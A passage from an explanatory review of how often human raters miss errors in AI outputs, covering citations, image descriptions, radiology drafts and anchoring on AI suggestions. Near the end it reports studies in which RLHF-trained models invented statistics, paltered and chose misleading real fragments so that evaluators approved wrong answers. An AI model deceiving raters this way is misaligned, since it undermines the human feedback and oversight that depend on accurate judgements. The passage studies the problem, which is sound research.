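Here p is the probability that the voter prefers answer A, and s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the strengths of the two systems. The variable x is how much more of some feature answer A has than answer B, on a normalised scale, and β is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.21, so voters tended to prefer answers with more of them.

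A language model then broke the answers from about 800 conversations into claims, read the cited pages and labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. One extra unit of supporting citations multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.34 (coefficient 0.29), and one extra unit of irrelevant citations multiplied them by about 1.31 (coefficient 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

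This suggests that people check citations poorly, but the evidence has limits. If the labelling model often confused supporting with irrelevant citations, the two coefficients would move closer together even if voters could tell the difference. The "irrelevant" group also included claims that went only slightly beyond their source, which a voter might reasonably value. Contradictions were probably rare, so their effect would have to be large to show up in 800 conversations. The analysis is also correlational. Voters preferred longer answers too, and a system that searches more widely may both write a better answer and cite more pages.

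Each vote records only which answer the voter thought was better overall. Someone might open an irrelevant source, notice the problem and still vote for that answer because it was more useful. Another voter might open nothing and cast the same vote. We therefore can't tell from the votes at which step checking failed, or whether anyone tried to check. But going by these numbers, a developer who trained on the votes would reward an irrelevant citation nearly as much as a supporting one.

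### Why did researchers prefer fewer citations?

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite pattern. They analysed two datasets in which researchers compared AI answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, while ResearchQA has only 169, from a pool of 31 annotators with PhD-level training.

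The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

A mismatch here means that the text cites, say, source 7 when the reference list stops at 6, or that the list contains an entry the text never cites.

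The evidence doesn't show that experts check citations and the public doesn't, because a reader can spot a mismatch without opening the source. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their results can't show that experts penalise irrelevant citations. The annotators could open the sources, but that doesn't tell us how often they did. Hou and colleagues warn that experts can make lazy or heuristic judgements of citation quality.

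The preference for fewer citations needs a different explanation, which may be partly statistical. Diversity measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. Six citations of one paper have a diversity of 0, and six citations of six papers have a diversity of log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.6. Because the regression includes both features, the negative figure for "more citations" applies to answers with equal diversity, so it mostly reflects a dislike of citing the same sources repeatedly. Adding a new source raises both the count and the diversity, and in ResearchQA the gain from diversity was larger than the loss from the count. Search Arena's citation count doesn't separate the two effects.

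The tasks also differed. Both answers in a SciArena comparison drew on the same retrieved papers, so more citations didn't mean that the model had searched more. In Search Arena, more citations could reflect more searching. One system there won 64% of its comparisons when it used a large amount of search material and 58% with a medium amount.

Expertise may still matter, because a researcher may recognise a paper's title and know that the paper is about something else. These datasets can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task, since the experts and the public judged different answers to different questions. For mismatches, though, whether the fault is visible seems to be enough of an explanation. Testing what expertise adds would require giving both groups the same answers, some with visible faults and some with faults that only the source reveals.

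### Finding the passage

A reader who opens the source may find a long paper with no indication of where to look. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, a 2026 study from City St George's, University of London, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for their own work. The participants thought aloud for 30 minutes, then answered interview questions, and learned only afterwards that the study was about verification.

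One participant, checking a claim about "mind perception theory", searched the paper for that phrase and found the passage only after deleting "theory". Others had less success, because the model had reworded the source or because they had forgotten the exact wording by the time they opened the paper. Two participants followed links to a missing or different page, and one participant searched for a reference that the model had invented.

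If a reader searches the cited source for a claim and finds nothing, the claim may be unsupported, or the source may express it in other words. The reader has to go through the rest of the source to find out which, as with plausible additions to a summary.

Direct quotations are easier to check, since the exact words should be in the source. Xu and colleagues tested a version of their assistant that compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green, yellow or red according to how well they matched. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 were yellow or red. The researchers reviewed all 84 and found that 79 were wrong. The model had fabricated 37, misattributed 36 and paraphrased the other six.

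Clicking a quotation in this version took the reader straight to the matching passage, which removed most of the second step. The number of people who opened a source rose from 11 to 17. Average views per person rose from 1.8 to 2.6, but this increase was not statistically significant. The clearest change in how people used the documents was a rise in visits of under 30 seconds, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. A reader can confirm a quotation in that time but can rarely check it against the rest of the report.

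### Judging whether the source supports the claim

None of these citation studies both showed people the cited passage and scored their judgements of support against gold labels. Annotators at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, have labelled support, but the comparison of their fresh and pre-filled labels is mainly evidence about anchoring. So the miss rate at this third step is unknown for cited claims. The closest evidence is the low initial agreement between Seo and colleagues' two reviewers, who could see the document but were judging unusually hard cases.

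Many of the difficult judgements involve a source that is nearly right. Here are three invented claims that cite the notice about the Ellerby bridge:

| Claim | What the notice supports |
|---|---|
| "The bridge closed on 3 March, which has hurt local shops." | The closure, but nothing about shops |
| "Repairs will take eight weeks." | The council expects them to take eight weeks |
| "Cracked cables often force bridges to close." | Cracked cables closed this bridge |

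The first claim has partial support. A rater who can only answer yes or no may give it the same credit as a mostly faithful summary. If the form has a "partial" option, two raters can notice the same problem and still disagree about whether the unsupported half matters enough to label the whole claim "unsupported". Splitting the sentence into two claims would remove that choice.

The second claim drops a qualifier, so it presents a forecast as fact. As with the "40%" error in the sales-tax summary, raters won't catch this by searching for the number. Some would notice the change but accept it as normal shortening.

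The third claim cites a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. All the important words match, and the claim sounds like something the page might contain. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call a similar effect the "illusion of relevance". Several of their participants saw sources whose titles or descriptions seemed to fit the question but which didn't support what the answer implied. One said, "I wouldn't know that until I really checked the paper." Another had asked about one impairment, and the answer named that impairment at the top but then gave a result for blind people.

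Even an exact quotation may not support the claim it is cited for. One participant checked a quotation and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant accepted it as correct, but whether it was depends on the words left out. Software that only compares wording can't check whether a quotation supports the model's sentence.

### What researchers say about their own checking

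The participants in the City St George's study knew that the tools made mistakes. Nine of the 16 said they didn't trust the tools but used them because they were helpful. Participants described weighing the effort of checking against the value of the information, and they were stricter about material for their own papers than about background reading.

Six participants put off checking until they needed to use the information in their work. This saves effort on claims they will never use. But by then they have already read the claim, and it may shape their thinking even if they never include it in a paper. Visani Scozzi and colleagues worry that researchers new to a topic may never check at all.

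Participants often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking them. When they knew the paper, they sometimes noticed that something was off in the summary and went back to the original. One participant admitted to accepting information on an unfamiliar topic if it sounded plausible, although others said that checking mattered most on unfamiliar topics.

A successful check could also discourage the next one. The participant who accepted the two-part quotation had checked it only because the tool had produced inaccurate quotations before, and they did not check the next two.

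Six participants pointed out inaccuracies but carried on without looking further. One saw that an answer named GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can process images, and decided that it didn't matter. That may have been sensible for the participant's purpose. But a paid rater who did the same would label the claim correct, and nobody could tell from the label that the rater had noticed the error.

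These accounts come from 16 people, and thinking aloud in front of a researcher may have made them more careful than usual. Thinking aloud also reveals only the decisions people are aware of making, so it leaves out claims they read without wondering whether to check them.

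## What do people miss in image descriptions?

A rater checking a summary can search the document for a name or a number, but a photo has no wording to match, so the rater has to turn each phrase of the description into something to look for. Suppose a model describes a photo of the Ellerby ferry: "Three cyclists in red jackets stand to the left of the ferry. A dog sits on the deck, and a sign says NO CARS."

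| Claim | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|
| Three cyclists | Find every cyclist, including any half-hidden ones, and count them |
| In red jackets | Find the jackets and judge their colour |
| To the left of the ferry | Find both and compare their positions |
| A dog on the deck | Look until a dog turns up or there is nowhere left to look |
| A sign that says NO CARS | Find the sign and read what it really says |

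The claim that there is a dog is the hardest of these to reject. A rater can confirm it as soon as they see a dog, but can rule it out only after looking everywhere a dog might be, including behind the railings. Plausible additions to a summary pose the same problem, but it is easier to know when you have finished reading a document than when you have finished searching a picture, so a rater may stop searching too early.

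### One wrong noun

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of checking directly in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. They took captions people had written for photos and swapped one noun for a related one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". They showed 984 captions, about half of them altered, to 738 native English speakers. Three people judged each caption with the photo in view.

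All three raters caught the error in 78.9% of the altered captions, exactly two caught it in 15.6%, and one or none caught it in the remaining 5.5%. A majority therefore caught 94.5% of the errors, but the average rater caught only 89% to 91% and missed about one in ten. When a majority rejected an altered caption, a majority also picked out the altered word 97% of the time, so they were mostly objecting to the actual error.

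The same arithmetic gives a false-alarm rate of 12% to 15%, but some of those false alarms were fair objections. One original caption described a "drown and white dog", and another called a bicycle a motorcycle.

Some of the misses are debatable too. All three raters accepted a caption that described a cat next to an open "keyboard", when the original word was "laptop". A laptop has a keyboard, so this is barely an error.

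The task was also close to the easiest form of caption-checking. Each caption was one sentence, the swapped noun always replaced a prominent object, and each person judged only four captions. A test of machine judges suggests that swapped nouns are much easier to detect than the errors models make unprompted. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-5-mini scored 94.6 on the 2017 captions but only 69.7 on descriptions written by GPT-4o. The difference may not be as large for people, but one in ten is probably too low an estimate of the share of errors they would miss in a long description by a recent model.

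### Labels for present and absent objects

POPE is a popular benchmark for testing whether models report objects that aren't in a photo. It consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and its answer key comes from MS COCO, a large photo collection in which people labelled 80 kinds of object. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people look at all 500 of POPE's photos again and agree on new labels.

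| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Object absent | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The COCO annotators were labelling photos, not checking a model's claims, so these aren't miss rates. But labelling an absent object as present is the same mistake as accepting a description that includes it. Annotators usually made this mistake because the photo contained something similar. They labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop.

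The objects that annotators overlooked were usually hard to see. They missed people in the background or behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a sliver of carrot in some coleslaw. The ambiguous labels mostly depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a "bear" or an airport vehicle is a "car".

The low error rate for absent objects understates how often people overlook objects, because most absent objects are obviously absent, like a giraffe in a kitchen. One of POPE's three sets of "absent" questions picks objects at random, and only 0.3% of those labels were wrong. But if a photo has four of the 80 kinds of object labelled, 76 are left, and 0.3% of 76 is about 0.23, which would mean one overlooked kind of object in every four or five photos. This estimate is rough because it depends on about five wrong labels. In the set that picks objects likely to appear alongside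 the labelled ones, 2.2% of the labels were wrong and 7.3% were ambiguous.

This also affects the 2017 experiment, because Shekhar and colleagues used the COCO labels to check that the object named by the new noun wasn't in the photo. A few of their "wrong" captions may therefore have been true.

Correcting the labels also changes how accurate models appear. InternVL2.5-26B ranked first of 17 models on POPE's original labels but tenth on the corrected ones. In tests of *SpecLook* (2026), a method that lets an AI system answer easy questions after a single look at the image, 234 of these quick answers counted as wrong under POPE's original labels. According to the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, leaving 56 real errors.

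### Can careful checking work?

HalDec-Bench suggests that it can, but with a drawback. Saito and colleagues collected about 104,000 sentences, mostly from image descriptions by ten models. Annotators saw the image and marked each sentence "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown". "Unknown" was for claims they couldn't judge from the image, such as those about a smell, the wind or an object too small to recognise.

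The researchers first tried out five annotators on 100 images and gave no more work to those who did badly. After that, they checked every batch of about 200 images and sent poor batches back. Several annotators voted on each sentence, and the researchers reviewed any sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators called incorrect. A simple majority vote would have overruled an objection from the only annotator who had looked closely enough.

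At the end, the researchers re-inspected 539 sentence labels and judged 97% of them correct. That is a good result for subtle errors in model-written text, but the researchers had made some of the original labeling decisions themselves, and an outside reviewer might have judged some sentences differently.

The 97% is also overall accuracy, not a miss rate. Annotators labelled about 16% of the benchmark's sentences incorrect. If the sample was typical, it had about 87 sentences labelled incorrect and 16 wrong labels. The process missed 16 of 103 real errors, or about 16%, if all the wrong labels were misses, and none if they were all false alarms. That range is for the whole process, and a single annotator working without the reviews would probably miss more.

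### Where three people disagree

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset for SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition to detect errors in what models write about images. The dataset contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, in four languages. Three annotators saw the image, the question and the answer, and highlighted whatever the image didn't support. The organisers kept each annotator's marks separate. Most of the answers came from five models, but people wrote 1,600 of them (counting translations) and deliberately put a mistake in each one.

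The answers with written-in mistakes give a minimum miss rate. The annotators' agreement score for whether these answers contained an error was 0.57. With two options, the score is twice the share of pairs who agree, minus one, so about 78.5% of pairs agreed and 21.5% disagreed. Every one of these answers should contain an error, so in each disagreement one of the two annotators missed it. The average annotator therefore missed at least half of 21.5%, or about 11%. The true rate is higher if two annotators sometimes missed the same error, or if some objected only to a different part of the answer. It is lower if some of the intended mistakes weren't really mistakes.

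On a random sample of the models' answers, the agreement score was only 0.41, so about 30% of pairs disagreed. We can't turn this into a miss rate because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, but it suggests that the errors people invent are clearer than the ones models make.

Annotators disagreed much more about which words to highlight. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% to 86% of the highlighted characters were marked by only one of the three annotators. As with the marks on hotel highlights, we can't calculate a miss rate from this low overlap.

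Much of the disagreement is about where an error begins and ends. In one example, a model's answer describes a black sheep as grazing and then describes its lowered head. One annotator marked four short phrases, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the whole answer. All three rejected the claim that the sheep is grazing, but fewer than half of the characters have marks from all three. Long passages like this also make up much of the highlighted text, since the worst tenth of the answers contain over half of the highlighted characters.

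Annotators also have to decide how much can be inferred from a picture. The instructions allowed "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower was in the background, but not "a beach in Thailand" for a generic tropical beach. Ehsan and colleagues found that some locations marked as errors were correct guesses that were hard to verify from the image.

### Which errors do people notice, and which do they mind?

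None of these datasets gives a reliable human miss rate for each type of error. The 2017 experiment tested only swapped nouns. In SHROOM-Visions, invented and misdescribed things make up 80% to 88% of the errors, which leaves much less data on counts and misread text. Wrong attributes and wrong spatial relations both fall under "misdescribed", so the labels don't distinguish between them. Annotators also often disagreed about whether something was invented or misdescribed. For example, either label seems reasonable if a description mentions a bus and the photo shows a van.

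Some indirect evidence suggests that people mark misread text and wrong counts more consistently than other errors. Ehsan and colleagues compared the combined verdicts of five models with the annotators' highlights. The match was closest for misread text (a correlation of 0.55), followed by counts (0.44), invented things (0.40) and misdescribed things (0.36). Wrong numbers and misread words are short, so annotators should find it easier to mark the same characters. But the ranking may also reflect which errors are easy for the models, and it provides little evidence about errors that no annotator noticed.

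Machine judges and people may find different errors hard to catch. The detectors in HalDec-Bench were weakest on counts and on which way an object is facing. A person can usually count three cyclists easily, but may not bother to.

A rater may also notice an error and let it go because it seems minor. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 university students to rate Chinese image descriptions from 0 to 100 for quality. Each description had one wrong detail about a person, but the students weren't told that. They compared it either with the photo or with a correct description of the photo. These are the average ratings, estimated from the paper's statistical model, with lower scores for errors that seemed worse:

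| Wrong detail | Photo in view | Correct description in view |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 26 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 38 |
| Age | 53 | 51 |
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 |

Seeing the photo made errors in the colour and type of clothing seem worse, but made little difference for the other two kinds of error. Students also responded faster to errors in gender and colour.

A rating of 53 could mean that students noticed the wrong age but didn't mind much, or that some of them didn't notice it. The ratings therefore don't show which errors people miss, though a lenient rater would probably pass those in the bottom half of the table more often. The order was also different in a similar experiment from 2020, where crowdworkers who saw both the photo and a correct description judged colour errors worst, then gender, clothing type and age. Sun and colleagues used only eight photos in the main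 experiment and didn't test counts, positions or misread text.

### Radiologists checking AI drafts

A radiologist who signs a report drafted by a model is supposed to check it against the scan. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested this in a small study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, with one radiologist, two residents and 20 chest CT scans. With the scan open, the readers edited either a standard template for a normal chest or a draft that GPT-4 had adapted from the original report. The researchers planted one to three errors in the drafts for half of the scans.

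The reports that started from drafts averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors (about eight errors in 30 reports), compared with 0.38 for those that started from the template (about 11 in 29). The difference was not statistically significant. The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds.

The drafts saved time without obviously making the reports worse, but we can't tell from the study how many of the planted errors the readers caught. The eight remaining errors could be planted ones or the readers' own, and the count left out errors too minor to matter clinically. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, real or invented, which should have helped readers notice the invented ones. But if the draft had left a finding out, the reader saw only an ordinary line saying that everything was normal, and had to find the problem in the scan.

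In two other studies, researchers planted errors in reports and counted how many of the errors radiologists found. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports. Senior radiologists missed 10.7% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents missed 20%. Some of the errors were spelling mistakes or confusions of left and right, which a reader may be able to spot without a scan.

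In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports that each had five to seven planted errors. They logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading, so they left at least 16% unlogged. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. These counts don't establish how well the radiologists would check a report against a scan.

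A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, had a much worse result. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. With the mammograms in front of them, inexperienced readers chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The figures don't show how often the radiologists would have misjudged the same mammograms without a suggestion, and accepting a category takes less work than checking a full report.

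Readers can also reject a model's output when it is right. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), residents and medical students read 35 chest X-rays, and the AI model alone did better than the readers did with its help. The readers must have wrongly overruled the model more often than they corrected it, at least on the researchers' measure.

It is hard to measure what reviewers miss in radiology reports because doctors often disagree about what a scan shows. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers accepted 70.5% of chest X-ray reports written by AI, but only 73.3% of those written by radiologists. A reviewer's decision to accept or reject a report doesn't establish whether it is correct.

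Errors that reviewers miss can also end up in the gold labels. In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues had four gastroenterologists correct ChatGPT's descriptions of 1,816 endoscopy images. The experts found only 30% fully correct. The researchers then used the corrected text to train and score other models, so a model would have been marked correct for repeating any error the experts had missed.

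## Do fluent text and ready-made answers mislead raters?

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists often went along with a wrong suggestion even though they could see the mammograms. The suggestion was only a category, but most raters also read a model's prose, which can also mislead them.

Confident wording may make an error look right. A rater who would check "the ferry may take cars, though I'm not sure" might accept "the ferry takes cars" without checking. A ready-made answer, such as a form with "supported" already ticked, may become the starting point for the rater's own judgement, whatever its wording. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. RLHF may also make errors harder to spot over time, because it rewards errors that raters approve.

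A developer can counter fluent text by asking the model for plainer wording, and ready-made answers by hiding them until the rater has decided. Neither remedy would do much about a model that has become good at defending wrong answers.

### Does confident wording hide errors?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers saw the whole request next to each response, so they had the source for the summaries and product descriptions, but not for the how-to answers. They marked whether each response misrepresented the request and whether it was factually wrong, using Google or Wikipedia to check facts. The researchers carefully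 marked 300 of the responses themselves.

| Wording | Misrepresents the request: crowd | Misrepresents the request: researchers | Factually wrong: crowd | Factually wrong: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |

If the researchers were right and their subset was typical, the crowd missed at least 87% of the assertive responses that misrepresented the request and at least 42% of the cautious ones. The true rates would be higher if some of the crowd's objections were mistaken.

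The researchers' percentages come from few responses, though. They are consistent with 11 errors in 57 assertive responses and 7 in 48 cautious ones, so the true error rates could easily be the same. Crowdworkers more clearly treated the two kinds of response differently. They objected to cautious responses about three times as often as to assertive ones, although the researchers found no more errors in the cautious ones.

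That could mean confident wording hides errors, or hesitant wording draws objections whether or not anything is wrong. In signal-detection terms, raters' threshold for objecting may have moved while their ability to tell right from wrong stayed the same. The published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they don't show whether the crowd and the researchers objected to the same responses.

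Part of the effect may come from a general impression of quality. The researchers found needless repetition in 10.5% of the assertive responses, while the crowd found it in only 1.2%. Raters can notice repetition without a source, so credulity about facts can't explain that gap, although the gap is based on about six responses. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers responses that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rated these as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. They also reported self-contradiction more often in these responses, but didn't mark them down for repetition or formatting. A bad impression therefore seems to have affected only some of their judgements.

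Complicated language had no such effect. The crowd found misrepresentations at about a quarter of the researchers' rate whether the models used short, simple words or technical ones.

The experiment also couldn't test fluency, because fewer than 1% of responses from the 2023 models it used had grammar or spelling mistakes. Raters who once treated clumsy writing as a warning sign won't find it in a recent model's responses. A cleaner test would show raters the same false claim with the source on screen, worded confidently for some and hesitantly for others. Including correct claims in both wordings would show whether wording also affects how often raters wrongly flag them. No one seems to have run this test yet.

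### Checking a value that is already filled in

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value, "according to the AI", for a particular year and type of emission. Participants had to say whether the value was correct, with the table and the rules for reading it on the same screen. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted the errors.

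| Planted error | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 18% |
| Number from the wrong year or emission type | 23% |
| Number that breaks one of the rules | 69% |

These are high miss rates for a single number and a short table. But everyone in the experiment saw a suggested value, so the results don't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one.

Difficulty probably explains much of the result for the rule-based errors. One table had a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it, although simply going along with the "AI" would have given the right answer.

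Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, both wrong and right, which is what a higher threshold for rejecting would produce. Accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra work and 66% without). A developer who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice that the extra work had produced more misses and fewer false alarms.

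Beck and colleagues had also asked some of the participants for their views on AI a week or more beforehand. Those who viewed it favourably missed more errors, while the sceptics raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. Participants treated the next seven suggestions much the same whether the first three had been all right or all wrong, so they don't seem to have based their trust on early experience with the tool.

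### Do people agree more with a label they can see?

The TREC 2024 Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Track was a competition for systems that retrieve web passages and write answers citing them. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgments of whether the citations supported the answers. An assessor saw one sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose "full support", "partial support" or "no support".

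On 22 topics the assessors worked from scratch, and on another 14 they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. They chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see it. The published figures also show where agreement rose:

| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agreed, working from scratch | Assessor agreed, seeing the label |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
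| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The overall rise isn't a side effect of a different mix of labels, because Cohen's kappa also rises, from about 0.33 to 0.57.

Most of the change was in "partial support", the vaguest category. When GPT-4o's label was "full support", assessors answered "no support" about 13% of the time in both conditions. They seem to still reject labels that are plainly wrong but defer to GPT-4o when the case is arguable.

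There are at least two other explanations. The assessors saw different topics in the two conditions, so the 14 topics with visible labels may have been easier. GPT-4o may also have been right more often than the assessors, in which case seeing its label could have helped them notice something they had overlooked.

### Anchoring or correction?

To look into the disagreements, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of them from scratch. This independent judge sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor:

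| Original condition | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the first assessor |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-4o's label visible | 52% | 37% |

So some of the extra agreement could well come from assessors correcting their own mistakes. Suppose that seeing GPT-4o's label makes assessors switch to it on 16 of every 100 sentences, and that these 16 are typical of the sentences on which GPT-4o and assessors working from scratch disagreed. The independent judge would side with the new label about eight times, the old one about five times, and neither about three times. The labels would improve overall, even though assessors would have abandoned a correct label in about five of the 16 cases.

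This is only a rough guide, because it takes one person's judgement as the gold label. The re-judging also covered only disagreements, so it left out every case in which anchoring does harm, which is when GPT-4o is wrong and an assessor who can see its label accepts it.

If assessors drift towards GPT-4o's judgments, they will probably accept more unsupported sentences, because GPT-4o was more lenient. It chose "no support" for 18% of the sentences, while assessors working from scratch chose it for 35%. Some of the assessors' objections were mistaken, though, so they would also raise fewer false alarms.

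*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a longer account of the study, gives examples of both mistakes. One answer said Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor chose "no support". Another assessor chose "full support" for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a break-up, although the passage didn't support it. The researchers suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they remembered about a topic.

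An experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) avoids the problem of different topics because every group labelled the same 200 quotes from community conversations in New York. People labelled themes such as vaccine hesitancy, and only some groups saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions pulled people's labels strongly towards the model's and generally made people more confident. They didn't save time, though this may be because the assisted groups had an extra question to answer.

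These labels are partly a matter of opinion, so we can't count misses. But Schroeder and colleagues found that the model's measured performance rose significantly when they used the assisted labels as gold labels. The same model scored higher because its answers were being compared with labels from people who had already seen them.

One way to avoid this is to show the model's answer only after the rater has committed to a judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when annotators labelled what short texts revealed about their speakers, and comparing the two answers still exposed things people had overlooked. Most of the labels people applied in an earlier, routine round of annotation were right, but they often applied only about half of the labels they should have. That figure comes from texts selected because of disagreements, so it overstates the problem in the full collection. The second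 look takes extra time, and a rater can still defer to the model then, but the first answer remains on record.

### Doctors and drafted replies

A draft is a longer ready-made answer. Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and doctors can edit and send the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent.

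Doctors can edit a draft without correcting its errors, so these edits don't show that drafts have little anchoring effect. The drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies, so a doctor might cut some polite sentences and leave in a wrong dose. Researchers often measured how much of the wording changed and how long the message was, but neither measure shows whether an error survived. To measure how often doctors miss errors, researchers would need to give them drafts with known errors and check what they sent. To isolate anchoring, they would also need doctors to answer the same messages without a draft, because doctors might make some of the same mistakes on their own.

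### Can training make errors more convincing?

The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment tended to give assertive responses higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). A developer who trains on such scores may therefore unintentionally make a model more assertive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, well above the share before training. But the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

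Those results concern what models write. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; published at ICLR 2025) also measured how many wrong answers people approved before and after the model's training.

The researchers used stories and articles from a reading test called QuALITY, each with a question and two possible answers. A small model, Llama 2 7B, picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. They trained this model using a reward model, a second model that predicts what people would approve of. They built one reward model from people's judgements of arguments on this task and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots.

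The 35 human evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The researchers had removed ten others after a training round for doing badly or blindly agreeing with the model. Evaluators saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument. They had three minutes and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one.

| Source of the reward model | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
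|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The wrong verdicts include false alarms. The last two columns are miss rates for whole answers, and they cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model defended the same wrong answer both times. The rise of about 24 points in both rows must therefore come from the arguments or from chance. Most individual evaluators did worse after the model's training.

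The trained model's arguments were more consistent. Before training, the model began one argument by defending answer A and ended it by defending B, which gave the evaluator an easy reason to reject it. After training, the model was better at inventing evidence and at choosing real fragments of the passage that seemed to support it. In a question about the economics of open-access publishing, it invented statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

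A search of the passage might have exposed an invented statistic quickly, but not a real fragment taken out of context.

### How much could they read in three minutes?

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), or roughly 3,750 English words at 0.75 words per token. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need almost 16 minutes to read a passage of that length. To finish in three minutes, they would have to read 1,250 words a minute.

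At the slower speed, an evaluator can read 720 words in three minutes. The question, the options and the argument might take up 170 of those, leaving time to read 550 words of the passage, or about 15% of it. So although the evaluators had the full source on screen, their task was closer to searching than to checking a short document.

Suppose that one place in the passage settles each question, and an evaluator reads a random 15% of the text and guesses if they miss that place. They would miss it in 85% of cases and guess wrong in half of those, giving an error rate of 42.5%. This is close to the 40.8% and 42.9% measured before RLHF. The match may be a coincidence, since the reading speed is an assumption and a sensible person would search for relevant words instead of reading at random. But the calculation shows that a shortage of time could produce errors on this scale without any persuasion.

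The model was right about half the time, and an evaluator who ignored the passage and tossed a coin would have been wrong in only about half of the cases, which is below the 58.5% error rate. Unless that figure is partly chance, the arguments must have made some people do worse than guessing.

Three minutes isn't unusually short for real feedback. Wen and colleagues note that developers often collect ratings from anonymous, untrained users who may spend about a minute on each.

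### Was the training realistic?

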